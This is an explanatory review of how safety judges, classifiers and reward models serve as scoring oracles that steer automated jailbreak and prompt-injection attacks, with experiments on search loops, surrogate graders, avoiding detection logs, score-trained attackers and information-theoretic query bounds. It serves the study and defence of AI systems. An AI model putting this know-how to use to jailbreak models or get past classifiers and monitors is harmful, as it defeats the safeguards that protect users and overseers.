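# Safety judges and classifiers as optimization oracles for automated attackers

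## What safety judges are and what makes one an oracle

A safety judge is a program that reads what an AI model has written and grades it for harm. Researchers use judges to measure how easily an attacker can get dangerous help out of a model, and companies use similar programs to train models and to block requests in their products. An automated attacker can also use these grades, by trying thousands of inputs, checking the grade each one gets and building on the best. Security engineers use the word "oracle" for a source of answers that an attacker can exploit in this way.

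The target model is the AI model from which the attacker wants harmful output. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model give help its developers trained or configured it to refuse. Researchers look for jailbreaks through red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, either with its owner's consent or for research. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack worked.

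### Judges, classifiers, refusal detectors and reward models

One test can produce thousands of replies, and someone or something has to decide whether each attack worked. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, observes that almost every paper on jailbreaks reports an attack success rate, and that an automated judge assigns it, not a person. The crudest judge looks for stock refusal phrases and counts any other reply as a success. *JailMeter* (2026), which proposes stricter grading, rejects this method as too simple. Some researchers fine-tune a model to label harmful replies. The most common choice now is a large language model (LLM) judge, which is a general chat model instructed to grade replies.

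Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write an LLM judge as a function:

R = P_θ(X, C)

Here X is the text to grade, C is the context (instructions, criteria, any worked examples), θ stands for the model's parameters, and R is the result, which may be a number, a label, a ranking or a written reason. Giving the same model new instructions in effect creates a new judge. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that replies with the same meaning get considerably different grades depending on the instructions and the choice of model.

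A safety classifier runs alongside a deployed system and flags or blocks harmful inputs or outputs. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how the company uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content related to areas such as biology, which a slower reasoning model then reviews. In some launches, safety reasoning of this kind used as much as 16% of total computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's system, which includes a classifier that reads the whole exchange. A classifier's mistake can release a dangerous reply or block an innocent customer, whereas a judge's mistake makes a statistic less accurate. Classifiers are also separate from the target model's own training to refuse, and many tests leave them out. For example, the jailbreak results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) are for the model without its production classifiers.

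A refusal detector checks only whether the model declined. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) shows why this is different from checking whether the reply is harmful. If a user asks how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a program, a model may explain how or may refuse to discuss violence. Both replies are harmless, but only the second is a refusal. A model that is good at recognizing harm can also be poor at recognizing refusals. Llama Guard 2, an open safety model, scored 90.8 out of 100 at recognizing harmful replies on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. When the researchers counted every reply it labelled safe as a refusal, it scored 64.1 at recognizing refusals, below the 71.0 of a plain list of refusal keywords.

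A reward model scores responses, and developers train other models to earn high scores. They train the reward model itself on preferences, which are comparisons in which someone picked the better of two answers. The reward in safety training can also come from a safety classifier. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other and takes the reward for both from either source.

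| Grader | Who runs it | What it reads | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Researchers and testers | Replies to attacks, usually with the original request | Measuring whether an attack worked |
| Safety classifier | The company that operates the product | Live requests, replies or whole exchanges | Flagging or blocking harm |
| Refusal detector | Researchers and developers | Replies to harmful and harmless requests alike | Counting how often a model declines |
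| Reward model | Developers, during training | Responses from the model in training | Pushing that model toward higher-scoring responses |

The rows describe roles, and one program can fill several of them, so a grader's name is a poor guide to what an attacker can use it for. Rao and colleagues offer WildGuard both as an evaluation tool and as a filter in a live interface, where it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 79.8% to 2.4%. WildGuard is also one of the possible sources of reward in the self-play training just described. Many developers know Llama Guard as a filter, but *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) uses it to assign safety scores after the fact.

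### From measuring an attack to steering it

Cryptographers dealt with oracles long before anyone attacked a chatbot. Some servers revealed whether an encrypted message's padding, the filler that brings a message up to the required length, was well formed. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that an attacker could decrypt a message without the key by asking this yes-or-no question enough times. Even answers that are only weakly correlated with the truth are often sufficient for a program that can keep asking.

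In attacks on language models, an oracle is anything that an attacker can query repeatedly and whose answers guide a search, regardless of how it works internally. It can be wrong quite often and still be useful to the attacker. The literature also uses "oracle" in a nearly opposite sense, to mean a source of truth, and this is the sense Gao uses when declining to treat judges "as oracles".

The search itself has four steps:

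1. Propose. The attacker, usually another language model, writes a candidate input.
2. Query. The candidate goes to the target model, which returns a reply.
3. Score. The oracle grades the reply.
4. Keep. If the grade beats the best so far, the candidate becomes the starting point for the next proposal. Otherwise the attacker discards it and tries again from the old one.

The loop runs until an attempt succeeds or the attacker reaches its query budget, which is the number of queries it can send before cost, rate limits or bans stop it. If s_t is the grade of attempt t, the fourth step keeps the attempt when s_t > max(s_1, …, s_{t−1}). Gong and colleagues state this condition for attacks that span a whole conversation. In the attacks they study, the judge can also return a reason with its grade, and the model that writes the next attempt receives both. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024),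 a survey of red teaming, describes red teaming as a search with a space of possible inputs, a goal, and an operation that moves from one input to the next.

A combination lock shows why a graded score helps an attacker so much. Four dials of ten digits give 10,000 combinations, and a thief who learns only whether the lock has opened may have to try them all. If the lock clicks whenever a dial reaches its right digit, the thief needs at most forty tries. No safety judge gives feedback this clear, but a graded score shortens the attacker's search in the same way, by revealing partial success.

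A judge that only grades finished attempts for a table of results has no effect on those attempts. The same judge, with the same parameters, becomes part of the attack once its output determines the next attempt. Al Masoud and colleagues accordingly list "attack instrument" among the roles an LLM judge can play, alongside target, defence and means of evaluation.

Two recent experiments help show how much of an attack's success comes from the judge. In one, Gong and colleagues modified an existing attack on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The attack normally keeps revising an input until the judge's grade improves, but they let it move on from some turns without an improvement. The more such turns they allowed, the less often the attack succeeded. They conclude that the attack depends on a reliable sequence of rising grades. That is probably right, though skipping revisions also means making fewer attempts,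 which may explain some of the drop.

The second experiment has a better control, random choice. *Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) searched for 18 kinds of bad behaviour, such as sycophancy and blackmail, in three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model. The search extends several conversations at once and drops the weaker ones. The procedure stayed fixed while the signal that ranks conversations varied between an LLM judge, a low-compute estimate of future judge grades read from the target model's internal activity, and random choice. With the estimate, the highest grades the search reached were roughly 50% above those of Petri, a standard auditing tool, for the same amount of text processed. But random choice also beat Petri at every model size, so part of the gain came from exploring many branches rather than from steering. A claim that a grader "guides" an attack therefore needs a comparison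 with random choice, not just with an older method.

In the version where an LLM judge guided the search, a different model graded the results afterwards. This precaution matters because a search that optimizes for one judge's grades may exploit that judge's errors.

The idea of letting a grader drive the attack dates from February 2022, with *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). One model wrote questions, a chatbot of 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive replies. The researchers then trained the question-writing model using the classifier's probability that a reply was offensive as the reward. The share of offensive replies rose from 3.7% to over 40%, as measured by the same classifier. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) did much the same with a harm classifier built for its particular target.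 Refinement loops with a language model as judge also appeared in 2023. The best known are PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites an input in response to feedback, and TAP, which branches the rewriting into a tree and prunes the branches that a judge rates poorly. In 2026 both approaches are routine. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) collected 228 works on red teaming, 190 of them on automated methods, and used PAIR as the fixed attack in its own experiment. Defenders use these loops too. *SecPO* (2026) hardens a model against attacks that have been refined using a judge's scores and comments. OpenAI trains an attacking model, GPT-Red, by rewarding it for each valid failure it draws out of defending models, which are rewarded for resisting.

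### Private and hosted oracles

For a defender, the most important fact about an oracle is where it runs. A private oracle is a grader that attackers run on their own machine, so no company can limit, charge for or see their queries. Running one needs little hardware. Gao ran a well-known harm classifier and three chat models as judges on a single free graphics processor, and the compressed classifier still matched the original's stored predictions on 98.7% of items. Graders are also easy to get. Of the ten other grading tools that Rao and colleagues compared in 2024, eight had parameters that anyone could download, and OpenAI has since released two safety models under a permissive licence.

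A hosted oracle is the defender's own classifier, which attackers reach only through the product. They send a request, see whether it gets through, and learn something about where the boundary lies. Each request takes time or costs money, and the company can log it. Probing may also change how the system responds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts the company considers higher-risk, and that its monitoring takes in more context for high-risk users. If probing marks an account as risky, the attacker ends up searching against a stricter system than the one they started with, and some of what the early requests revealed no longer holds.

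The private oracle looks better on every count so far, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that it only grades replies, which the attacker must still get from the target model. When the target is a hosted product, each attempt passes through the company's servers, so only the grading is hidden from the company. The attacker still has a query budget for the target, and defenders measure safety against that budget. In one set of tests in the OpenAI system card, a model counts as safe at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A model that fails 1% of the time, independently on each attempt, would have about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of passing at a budget of 100. Attempts in a guided search are not independent, since each builds on the last, so the true figure could be well below that.

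The other weakness of a private grader is that it can estimate whether a reply is harmful, but the deployed classifier, which determines what gets through, may draw the line elsewhere. Attackers can try to narrow the gap with a surrogate, a model they control that imitates a judge or classifier they cannot inspect. *Steerable by Design* (2026) gives a harmless example, in which the researchers were testing their own models and had no need to avoid detection. Having a hosted model grade every step of their automated attack was too expensive, so they trained a small local model on roughly 60,000 of the hosted model's stored ratings. The local model's ratings put new texts in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.875, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The researchers used the local model to guide the attack and the hosted model to grade every result they reported.

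### Three borderline cases

A person who reads the replies meets the definition of an oracle. Someone who tries an input, reads the reply and decides what to change is privately scoring attempts and choosing which to keep by hand. People do this with better judgement than most programs, but they are slower. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) documents a large human exercise at Anthropic that yielded 38,961 attacks. In the same year, Perez and colleagues generated half a million test questions in just one of their conditions, and a classifier read all the replies. An automated search that had to wait for a human reader at every step would lose most of its advantage. People remain useful for difficult targets, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that Anthropic put its newer classifiers through more than 1,700 hours of human red teaming.

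Anyone can turn a general-purpose chatbot into a judge by asking it to rate harm, so attackers have a grader even if a defender keeps every classifier secret. The ratings may be poor. The three small chat models that Gao tested recognized between 6% and 65% of the replies that human annotators had marked as harmful. Whether such a judge is private or hosted depends on how the attacker gets it. A downloaded model is private. A commercial one, like the rating model in *Steerable by Design*, has features of both. It costs money and its provider can keep records, but the provider is often not the company under attack, and the rating doesn't determine whether anything is blocked. The records would also be hard to interpret, because safety researchers send the same kind of text for the same kind of grading.

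Of the three, a plain refusal with no score is the hardest for an attacker to use. It is still an oracle in the original cryptographic sense, because it distinguishes failure from possible success and the attacker can query it repeatedly. But on its own it gives the fourth step of the loop almost nothing to work with, since every failed attempt gets the same answer and none looks closer than another. The attacker can get a score from a private judge instead, as in the loop that Gong and colleagues describe, where rejected queries also go back for revision with the judge's score and reasons attached. How good that score can be depends on what the refusal contains. A stock sentence gives the judge little to grade, while a refusal that includes an explanation or part of an answer gives it more. In a product with several layers, a bare refusal may not show whether the target model or a separate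 classifier refused, so the attacker may not know which to work on next.

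## What a score must be like to guide a search

To guide an attacker's search, a score must show which of two failed attempts came closer to succeeding, and do so over thousands of comparisons without too many errors.

Two teams that built automated attacks in 2026 wrote down what they needed from a score. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, trained an attacking model on a judge's grades. They wanted a continuous score instead of a verdict, a judge that does not mistake empty or garbled replies for harmful ones, and a low enough cost to grade thousands of replies in each round of training. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, also asked for a continuous and fast score, but added that it should measure whether a reply would really help someone do harm. Together the two lists give four properties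 of a useful score:

1. It orders near-misses, so that the better of two failed attempts gets the higher score.
2. It is cheap in time and money.
3. It tracks real harm, not the look of compliance.
4. Empty or garbled replies do not fool it.

Yes-or-no judges can't rank near-misses. HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, comes with a classifier that in effect answers yes or no. Limbach and colleagues chose not to train on this classifier's answers because they give no credit for a partial success that the attacker could build into a full one.

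Limbach and colleagues ruled out one judge they tried, JailJudge, because it was about three times as expensive to query as the one they chose. Cost also led Wu and colleagues to reject large models and graders that run through a commercial interface. They instead trained a small grader to imitate the average harm score given by three larger language models. They say the hard part is making a grader both fast and accurate about harm. Their grader put new replies in roughly the same order as the larger models did (a rank correlation of 0.85).

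Some defences garble a model's replies on purpose. Circuit Breakers, for example, hardens a model by making its output empty or incoherent when an attack starts to work. Limbach and colleagues found that one safety classifier, AEGIS, marked empty replies as successful attacks, and that Llama Guard 3 and 4 gave high harm scores to abusive gibberish. An attacker who relied on such a judge would learn to elicit gibberish, and the error would grow because each round of training builds on whatever scored well in the round before. The team chose StrongREJECT, which rates a reply from 0 to 1 by how useful it would be to someone with the harmful aim and scores incoherent text near zero.

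StrongREJECT, like every judge, tracks real harm imperfectly. On a model hardened with Circuit Breakers, it scored an older attack as successful on 36.7% of requests, but a human reader who checked every reply behind that figure confirmed only 11.7%. Such a score can still guide a search if higher scores usually mean more harm. Limbach and colleagues tested this by regrading their results with the HarmBench classifier, which had played no part in training. By HarmBench's grading, training the attacker raised its success rate from 33% to 53% and from 28% to 53% on two other hardened models. On the Circuit Breakers model, the rate rose only from 50% to 60%, whereas StrongREJECT had shown a rise from 25% to 72%. Much of that larger rise was probably specific to StrongREJECT, the judge the attacker had trained on.

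### Swapping the score and keeping the search

The cleanest evidence that these properties matter comes from an experiment in which Wu and colleagues changed only the score. They ran the same search four times on 100 harmful requests, with the same budget but a different score to rank the attempts each time. The target was Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model that Meta released in 2023. They then graded the results with StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier, neither of which had guided the search.

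| Score that guided the search | Mean StrongREJECT score | HarmBench success |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.062 | 1% |
| Keyword overlap between request and reply | 0.099 | 2% |
| Likelihood of a compliant opening | 0.253 | 8% |
| Graded harm of the whole reply | 0.793 | 59% |

Keyword overlap is hardly better than chance because a reply can mention a topic at length without helping anyone. Many earlier attacks tried to increase the likelihood of a compliant opening, such as "Sure, here is". That likelihood gives the search some direction, but a model can begin agreeably and then write nothing useful. Computing it also requires access to the target model's internal probabilities, which the harm score did not have. The harm score still helped the attacker far more because it was based on reading the reply.

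However, this experiment used the score both to steer the search and to pick the attempt that counted as the result. When random numbers replaced the score, the reported attempt was in effect a random draw from everything the search tried. The 1% is therefore closer to the share of attempts that worked than to the share of requests that a blind search could break. A fairer baseline would run a blind search and then use the harm score to pick its best attempt.

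Another of the team's experiments comes close to this. They kept the harm score but used a search that often moved on to weaker attempts, though it saved the best one it found. This search succeeded on 5% of requests. With the same score and number of attempts, a plain search that always continued from several of the strongest attempts succeeded on 48%. Picking the best attempt helps little when the search is badly steered, so steering probably accounts for most of the difference in the table.

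The results also vary somewhat between runs. When Wu and colleagues reran the full attack on the same 100 requests, it succeeded on 67% instead of 59%, a difference too small to explain the gap between 8% and 59%. The automated grading also appears sound. Two people who had not seen the automated grades read 200 replies from two other target models. One judged 70.5% of the replies harmful and the other 72.5%, compared with 71% for the HarmBench classifier.

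It is less clear what the result means for current products. The target was more than three years old and had no safety classifier beside it. The search also needed about 877 queries per harmful request. An attacker can easily run that many on their own machine, but on a hosted product each query leaves an entry in the company's logs. When Limbach and colleagues ran preliminary tests on a hosted target, OpenAI suspended their account, even though they had research access for red teaming.

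An attacker can avoid those logs by searching against a local model and trying only the best results on the hosted one. Wu and colleagues searched against Llama-2-7B-Chat and tried the best results on GPT-5.4. The top-scoring attempt for each request never succeeded, and trying the top 25 raised the success rate to 10%. The harm score had ranked the attempts by Llama's replies, and that ranking poorly predicted how GPT-5.4 would reply.

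### When a bare verdict is nearly enough

An experiment from May 2026 makes graded scores look much less important. In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models*, Lin, Niu and colleagues trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. The attacker chose among several ways of revising an input and had five tries at each request. The target was Qwen3-8B, a small open model that reasons in writing before it answers. The researchers varied the reward and tested an attacker that chose its revisions at random.

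| What guided the revisions | Success within five tries | Average tries to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 64% | 4.53 |
| Yes-or-no reward | 82% | 3.10 |
| Judge's rating from 0 to 10 | 88% | 2.45 |
| The researchers' own reward | 96% | 1.71 |

The judge's rating beats random choice by 24 percentage points, and a bare verdict beats it by 18. The six-point difference could be chance, because Lin and colleagues give no margins of error for this comparison, but the rating does seem to make the attack quicker. The best result came from a reward that Lin and colleagues computed from the target model's internal activity. An attacker can read that activity only in a model they run themselves, so no hosted judge or classifier could reveal it. The figures are also somewhat circular, because GPT-4 both supplied the judge's rating and decided which attacks had succeeded.

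The two experiments suggest different answers about how much an attacker needs a graded score, mainly because their targets differed in difficulty. They do not directly contradict each other, since Wu and colleagues never tried a plain verdict. Against Qwen3-8B, random revisions worked about once in seven attempts (64 successes in roughly 470 attempts per 100 requests), while in the Llama experiment a randomly chosen attempt worked about once in a hundred. An attacker can learn from a plain verdict only if it is sometimes "yes". When successes are common, the attacker can learn from them and ignore the differences between failures, but when they are rare, nearly all the available information is in those differences.

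Limbach and colleagues measured this effect by checking, for ten harmful requests, whether an untrained attacker's first batch of attempts produced enough high-scoring replies to learn from. With a threshold of 0.3 out of 1, there were enough for all ten requests, both on an ordinary Qwen model and on the one hardened with Circuit Breakers. With a threshold of 0.6, there were enough for eight requests on the ordinary model but for only one on the hardened model. A verdict is a score with a single high threshold, so it would have left the attacker with almost nothing to learn from on the hardened model.

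The two attacks also used their scores differently. Wu and colleagues' search started over on every request. Lin and colleagues' attacker trained on 200 requests over thousands of attempts, so it could learn how often each kind of revision succeeded. A success rate is a graded score even when each answer that goes into it is yes or no. In Lin and colleagues' test, a real judge decided when an attempt had succeeded even when the revisions were random, so their 64% baseline is much more generous than the 1% baseline in the Llama experiment.

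Attackers facing a difficult target can train on an easier one. Limbach and colleagues tried this against GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model behind a content filter. As scored by StrongREJECT, an attacker trained directly on that product succeeded on 85.0% of requests within 128 tries, while one trained on a weaker open model, Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded on 92.5%. The researchers suspect that the second attacker earned rewards more often early in training. The difference could be due to chance, but even equal results would matter to a defender, because an attacker that can learn little from a system that refuses almost everything may be able to learn the same things from another model. Transfer does not always work, as the GPT-5.4 result shows, and Limbach and colleagues found that it weakened when the two models differed greatly in robustness.

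### How a score-trained attacker improves

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) followed such an attacker as it learned. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of them. Several defences were meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for its user, such as an email.

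One of the team's methods used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model on scores. The attacker did badly at first but improved greatly within a few rounds. Its scores rose gradually against most defences but jumped against Data Sentinel. This detector prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring a suspicious text, and flags the text if the model fails. Early attempts all got similarly low scores, but midway through training a few attempts partly worked, and the attacker quickly refined these into an attack that beat the detector. A tester who stopped before the jump would have concluded that the defence was sound. Low scores early in a search are therefore weak evidence of safety, especially if they are all equally low.

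In another case, the attacker raised its score without finding any real weakness. The defence was StruQ, which trains a model to ignore instructions hidden in data, and the score was the probability the target model assigned to a certain phrase. The attacker discovered that repeating a string many times raised this probability, because language models tend to continue a repetition. The score took little compute, was finely graded and ordered the attempts clearly, but it did not measure whether StruQ worked. The researchers checked all their attacks by hand for this reason, and they warn that safety classifiers used as judges are open to the same problem.

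Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, four of which were detectors that flag injected text. The automated attacker received each detector's confidence as well as its verdict. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the detectors and 71% of the time against the fourth. Nasr and colleagues did not repeat the attack with the verdict alone, so these results do not show how much the confidence value helped.

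A search also depends on the quality of its proposals. More than 500 people took part in the study's red-teaming competition, with limited information about the systems they were attacking. On the cases that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69% of cases. The comparison favours the humans because it pools many people's efforts, but it still suggests that inventive attackers can make up for poor feedback.

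### Progress scores for agents

Partial success is easier to define for an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by using tools such as email or payment systems. Most harmful tasks take an agent several steps, and an observer can count how many it completed. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, turn this into a score:

R = M / K

K is the number of tool calls in a known route to the attacker's goal, and M is how many of them the agent made in the right order, counting from the start of the route. In one example, a prompt injection told an agent to collect a company's chat messages and post them on a website. The attack failed after the agent had completed five of the six steps, so it scored 5/6, or 0.83. A success-or-failure verdict would have scored it the same as an attack that the agent ignored.

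Zhu and Yang trained the same attacking model in several ways and tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small open model working as an agent in a simulated office. Without training, its attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. Training only on whether each attack succeeded raised this to 37.0%. Training on progress scores raised it to 41.8%, but only when the researchers gave more weight to comparisons in which one attack got much further than the other. When all comparisons counted equally, the attacks took the agent slightly further along the harmful route than they did after training on success alone, but fewer succeeded. Small differences in progress may be mostly luck, so giving them full weight can teach the attacker to prefer attacks that are no better.

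A graded score rewards an attacker for partial success, but some kinds of partial success don't lead to full success. Limbach and colleagues saw this in a side experiment against the Circuit Breakers model. Training raised the average harm score on the training requests from 0.07 to 0.31, but the success rate, which counted only replies scoring above 0.8, fell. They suspect that the attacker had learned to ask for milder things, which the target supplied more often.

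The agent results fit the explanation for why Qwen3-8B was vulnerable to an attacker that saw only a verdict. More than a quarter of the attacks worked before training, so the attacker had plenty of successes to learn from, and training on end results alone produced 9 of the 13.8 points of improvement. Progress scores added the other 4.8 points, but that figure comes from one small target and 141 test cases. The advantage might well be larger against an agent that rarely completes a harmful task.

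Computing a progress score requires a record of every tool call the agent makes. The agent's owner has that record, but an outside attacker usually sees at most the end result. As long as the logs stay private, progress scores are therefore more useful for testing one's own agents than for attacking someone else's.

Zhu and Yang also used the most dangerous routes from their tests to build a monitor, which checks the material an agent reads and each action it proposes. With the monitor running, their attack's success rate fell from 41.8% to zero, while the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell only from 54.0% to 52.7%. But they did not retrain the attacker against the monitor, and most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked nearly perfect until someone adapted an attack to them.

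### Whether a diagnosis beats a number

Some judges give reasons with a grade, and these can identify what is wrong with a reply, for example that it is on topic but vague. This could in principle save an attacker many queries, because a language model that writes the next attempt can use the criticism as well as the grade.

Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, built an attack that uses both a continuous score and a diagnosis of this kind. With ten queries per request, it succeeded on an average of 84.4% of requests across five open models, against 72.6% for TAP, the best of three older attacks. On Claude Haiku 5.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the lead was only 19% to 15%, or four requests out of 100. The mean StrongREJECT score of that model's replies showed a larger gain, from 0.207 under TAP to 0.364, but most of the gain came from replies that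 still did not count as successes. With 40 queries per request, the new attack reached 31% and TAP 25%.

These results do not show that the diagnosis caused the improvement, because the new attack also used a different judge from the older ones, pursued several lines of attack at once, and restarted any that stalled. Tan and colleagues do not report a test that removes only the diagnosis, which would settle the question. The diagnosis may well add little, since the attacking model can read the target's reply for itself, and a capable one may notice that the reply is vague without being told. Diagnoses may matter more to weaker attacking models, or where the attacker learns that a reply was blocked but never sees it.

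The same judge also worked well as a defence. When Tan and colleagues used it to block high-scoring replies from one open model, the success rate of their own attack fell from 86% to 1%. That drop overstates the filter's effectiveness, because the attack had searched for replies that this judge scores highly. But the success rates of the three older attacks, which had used other judges, also fell to between 1% and 4%, so the filter seems to detect harmful replies in general. The researchers applied it only after each search had finished, so they did not test an attacker who searches with the filter in place for harmful replies that it scores low.

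## How much one answer tells an attacker

Information theory measures in bits how much an attacker learns from an answer. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Identifying one of eight equally likely possibilities takes three bits, because each such answer can halve the possibilities, from eight to four to two to one. In general, identifying one of M equally likely possibilities takes log2(M) bits.

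### Finding a hidden 20-bit string

Suppose an attacker must find a hidden 20-digit binary string. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 such strings, so the attacker lacks 20 bits of information. The attacker submits one string per query until one is correct.

If each answer is only "right" or "wrong", the attacker can do no better than try strings in any order without repeating one. Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, gives the average as (M + 1)/2 queries, which here is 524,288.5. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) points out that this limit applies to every search method, however clever. The reason is that "wrong" is almost certain in advance. If an answer is "yes" with probability p, it carries on average

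H(p) = p log2(1/p) + (1 − p) log2(1/(1 − p))

bits. For the first guess p is 1/1,048,576, and H(p) is about 0.00002.

If each answer gives the number of correct bits, the attacker can submit any string, then change one bit at a time, keeping each change that raises the count and undoing each one that lowers it. The first query and 20 changes are always enough to get all 20 bits right, for a total of 21 queries. This is the simplest form of the loop of proposing, scoring and keeping the better attempt.

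A middle case is an answer that gives only a band: 0–10 bits right, 11–13, 14–16, 17–19, or all 20. The simple loop can now get stuck. From a string with 11 bits right, any single change leads to 10 or 12, and neither is in a higher band, so the loop discards every change. But an attacker who knows where the bands begin can still find the string quickly:

1. Submit all zeros and all ones (2 queries). Every hidden bit matches exactly one of these strings, so their counts add up to 20. Unless both counts are 10, one string is in the bottom band and the other is above it.
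2. Find the edge of the bottom band (5 queries). Changing all zeros into all ones, one bit at a time from left to right, takes 20 steps, and each step moves the count by one. Somewhere along the way, two neighbouring strings have 10 and 11 bits right. Testing the string in the middle shows which half of the path contains the edge, and repeating this narrows 20 steps to 10, 5, 3, 2 and then 1.
3. Test the other 19 bits (19 queries). The attacker takes the string with 11 bits right and changes one bit of it at a time. If the bit was right, the count drops to 10 and the band changes. If it was wrong, the count rises to 12 and the band stays the same.
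4. Submit the corrected string (1 query).

The total is at most 27 queries. If both strings in step 1 have exactly 10 bits right, the attacker is already at the edge and needs fewer.

Even three possible answers can be enough to find the correct string. Suppose the attacker learns only whether a 20-bit string is fully right, exactly half right, or neither. About 18% of all such strings are exactly half right, so random guessing finds one in about six tries. The attacker then flips the first bit of that string together with each of the other bits in turn. The string stays half right only if exactly one of the two flipped bits was right. These 19 tests leave two candidates, and the whole search takes about 26 queries on average. For strings of n bits, Doerr reports that the best method needs n queries plus a number that grows only with the square root of n.

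| What the answer gives | Possible answers | Most bits it could carry | Bits in the first answer | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which bits are right | 1,048,576 | 20 | 20 | At most 2 |
| How many bits are right | 21 | 4.4 | 3.2 | At most 21 |
| One of five bands | 5 | 2.3 | 1.2 | At most 27 |
| Right, half right or neither | 3 | 1.6 | 0.7 | About 26 on average |
| Right or wrong | 2 | 1 | 0.00002 | 524,288.5 on average |

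The number of queries an attacker needs rises most at the bottom of the table, where all failures start to look the same. Going from 21 possible answers to five adds at most a handful of queries. Hiding the score only near the solution doesn't slow the attacker much either. *Unbiased Black-Box Complexities of Jump Functions* (2014) studied scores that are hidden when a string is almost right or almost entirely wrong. It found that, if the hidden region is small enough, an attacker can very probably recover the score with a fixed number of extra queries, however long the string.

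The order in which an answer counts bits also matters. If it gives the number of correct bits before the first mistake, as Zhu and Yang's progress score does for an agent's tool calls, the attacker knows exactly which bit to change next. About half the bits of the first guess are wrong, and fixing each one takes one query, so the search takes about 11 queries on average.

The toy example assumes a patient attacker who knows how the answers work, and a puzzle in which each bit counts separately. In a real request, changing one word can change the effect of all the others, so we can infer little from the example about how many queries a real attack needs.

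### Why most answers carry less than they could

An answer with k possible values carries at most log2(k) bits. The limit is 1 bit for a verdict, 2.3 bits for a rating from 1 to 5, and 6.7 bits for a probability rounded to two decimal places. Dividing the information an attacker lacks by this limit gives a rough minimum number of queries. For the hidden string with a full count, 20 bits divided by 4.4 bits per answer gives between four and five queries.

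An answer reaches the limit only if all k values are equally likely, and Doerr notes that they rarely are in a search. Most random strings have about half their bits right, so counts near 10 come up often and counts near 20 almost never do. Later in the search, changing one bit can only raise or lower the count by one, so the answer carries at most one bit of information, although the count has 21 possible values.

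By the same calculation, a bare verdict could give an attacker up to 0.6 bits of information about Qwen3-8B but at most 0.08 bits about the harder Llama target, at the success rates of random attempts.

Real graders also make mistakes, so an answer may carry less information about the truth than about the grader. Mutual information measures how much a signal Z reveals about an unknown T:

I(Z;T) = H(T) − H(T|Z)

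H(T) is the uncertainty about T, in bits, before seeing the signal, and H(T|Z) is the average uncertainty left afterwards. If T is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", I(Z;T) is 1 bit when the signal is always right and zero when it is pure noise. Most values in between correspond to fairly poor signals. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026), which is about eavesdropping, calculates that someone with 0.1 bits of information about a yes-or-no secret will still guess wrong at least 31.7% of the time. Conversely, a signal that is right 68% of the time carries only about 0.1 bits.

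If a grader's errors are independent, an attacker can compensate for them by asking about the same text repeatedly and taking the majority answer. The chance of a wrong conclusion then falls exponentially with the number of answers. Repetition doesn't help when the grader always makes the same mistake on the same text.

### A proposed law for the number of queries

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, used mutual information to propose a general law for attacks on language models. Z is everything the attacker sees after one query, and T is what the attacker wants to know, such as whether the reply counts as a successful jailbreak. If ε is the chance of failure that the attacker will accept, they claim that the minimum number of queries is

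N ≥ log2(1/ε) / I(Z;T)

They also claim that a good attacker can come close to this minimum. For an attacker who accepts a 1% chance of failure, log2(1/0.01) is 6.64. If each query gives 0.01 bits, the formula gives 6.64/0.01, or about 664 queries. If the product shows something that raises this by half a bit, to 0.51 bits per query, the formula gives about 13. A company could use a formula like this to decide how much to show its users and how many queries to allow.

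Kaneko and Baldwin presented the work at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, with tests on seven models. These were GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of the open model OLMo 2, and two versions of Meta's Llama 4. Besides jailbreaks, the tests covered attacks that extract a product's hidden instructions and attacks that recover text a model was supposed to have forgotten. The attacker saw one of four combinations of signals:

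- the model's answer alone
- the answer and the model's written reasoning
- the answer and its logits, the numbers from which a model calculates how likely each next word is
- the answer, the reasoning and the logits

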